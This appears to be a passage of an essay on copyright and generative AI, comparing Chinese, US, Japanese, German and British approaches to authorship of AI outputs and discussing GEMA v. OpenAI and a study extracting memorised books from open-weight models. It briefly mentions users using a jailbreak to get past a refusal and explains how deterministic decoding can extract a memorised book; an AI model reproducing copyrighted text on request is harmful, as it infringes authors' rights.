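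The Beijing court and the US Copyright Office therefore disagree about what counts as evidence of authorship. The court gave weight to the user's choices during the process, while the Office looks for human control over the expression in the output. The Beijing approach could protect a user whose prompts had little effect on the picture. The American approach could deny protection to someone whose choices plainly show in the picture, if they made those choices through text. A court could avoid both mistakes by comparing successive prompts with the pictures they produced, provided the user had kept them.

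Other countries' rules fall between these two or don't address the question. Japan's guidelines list the content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the user's selection and any later human changes as factors. A Munich court recently denied protection to AI-generated images that it found too generic, The Decoder reports, but it left open the possibility of protecting work with substantial human input. British law protects computer-generated works without a human author for 50 years and treats the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for the work as its author. That law dates from 1988, and it is unclear how it applies to generative AI. Either the platform that built the system or a user who typed a one-sentence prompt might qualify as the author.

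### Song lyrics from simple prompts

*GEMA v. OpenAI* concerned liability. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), published by GEMA's Swiss counterpart SUISA, reports that very simple prompts could get ChatGPT to output the complete lyrics of songs such as Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer".

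On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims against OpenAI for an injunction, information and damages (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found copying both in the model, which had memorised song lyrics, and in the answers that users received. A legal exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training material but not the training itself.

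OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and don't store particular texts. It also argued that users were responsible, because the lyrics could not appear without a prompt. The court disagreed, saying in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this." According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that the prompts were simple and that the models, not the users, generated the specific content. It also found that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained its models on them and operated the models, and that it was responsible for the models' architecture and for the memorisation.

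OpenAI was right that nothing appears without a prompt, but this shows only that the user helped cause the output. A user who asks for a song's lyrics by title chooses the song but supplies none of the lyrics. If the user had pasted in all the lyrics and asked ChatGPT to repeat them, most of the court's reasons would no longer apply. Many cases would fall between these two, such as when a user types the first verse or uses a jailbreak to get past a refusal.

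Conventus Law's *Germany Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court* reads the decision more broadly, as holding that prompts merely trigger the model and don't create independent liability. The published reasons don't clearly support that reading, since the court mentioned that the prompts were simple, and GEMA hadn't sued any users. The judgment wasn't final when the court announced it, and SUISA expected it to go to higher courts.

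In December 2025, a US federal judge in New York ruled that claims over infringing AI outputs can survive an early attempt to dismiss them, Sookman reports in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. Such a ruling decides only whether the allegations could amount to infringement, so it doesn't settle whether the platform or the user would be liable.

### How much of a book a model can hold

Lawyers on both sides of such cases tend to make sweeping claims about memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured it in more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models. By its measure, most of the models hadn't memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely. A deterministic procedure could extract the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from it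 almost verbatim, starting from only the book's first few words.

Deterministic decoding can reproduce a book that ordinary sampling almost certainly would not. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.999 at every step of a book that is 100,000 tokens long. Ordinary sampling would reproduce the whole book with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻⁴³. Greedy decoding, which is deterministic, would reproduce it every time because it always picks the most likely token. Researchers may therefore be able to extract a book in a laboratory even if chatbot users never receive it, so its absence from ordinary chats doesn't prove that the weights don't contain it.

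Under the Munich court's reasoning, the copy in the weights matters even if no user ever sees it. A platform could use an output filter to stop its answers from reproducing lyrics, but the copy in the model would remain.

Public weights also make it harder to decide who is responsible. OpenAI both trained and operated the models behind ChatGPT, so all the Munich court's reasons applied to the same group of companies. Meta trained Llama, but other people can run it on their own computers. On the court's reasoning, Meta would still be responsible for the choice of training data and the memorisation, but the operator would be whoever runs the model, who may also be the person writing the prompts.

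### Liable for a picture one doesn't own

A user can have too little control over an output to be its author and still be liable for infringement. Someone who photocopies a novel has no say over its words and gains no copyright in the copy, but has still copied the novel. A person must add original expression to be an author, but can infringe just by using someone else's. A user who asks for a famous cartoon character by name and posts the picture online may not have chosen any of its lines, but still chose the character and published the picture.

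The two tests therefore don't conflict in principle. The Copyright Office and the Munich court both attribute the specific content of an output to the system rather than to a simple prompt, though they applied different laws to different questions. The tests would conflict if, under the same law, one court found that a user had determined the exact expression in a picture when deciding liability, and another found that the same user hadn't determined it when deciding authorship.

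The Beijing approach links authorship more closely to liability for copying. If 150 prompts and later adjustments make a user the author of a picture, the same record would make it harder for that user to blame the platform alone if the picture copied a protected work. Under the American approach, a user could be refused copyright and still be sued. A person who commissions a forged painting is in much the same position.

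Liability depends more on whether the user chose what to copy than on whether they controlled how the output looked. A user who asks for a story about a boy at a school for wizards and unknowingly receives a page of *Harry Potter* chose neither the book nor its words. A user who asks for the first chapter by title has chosen the book, and if they publish the chapter, they have a much weaker case that only the platform is liable.
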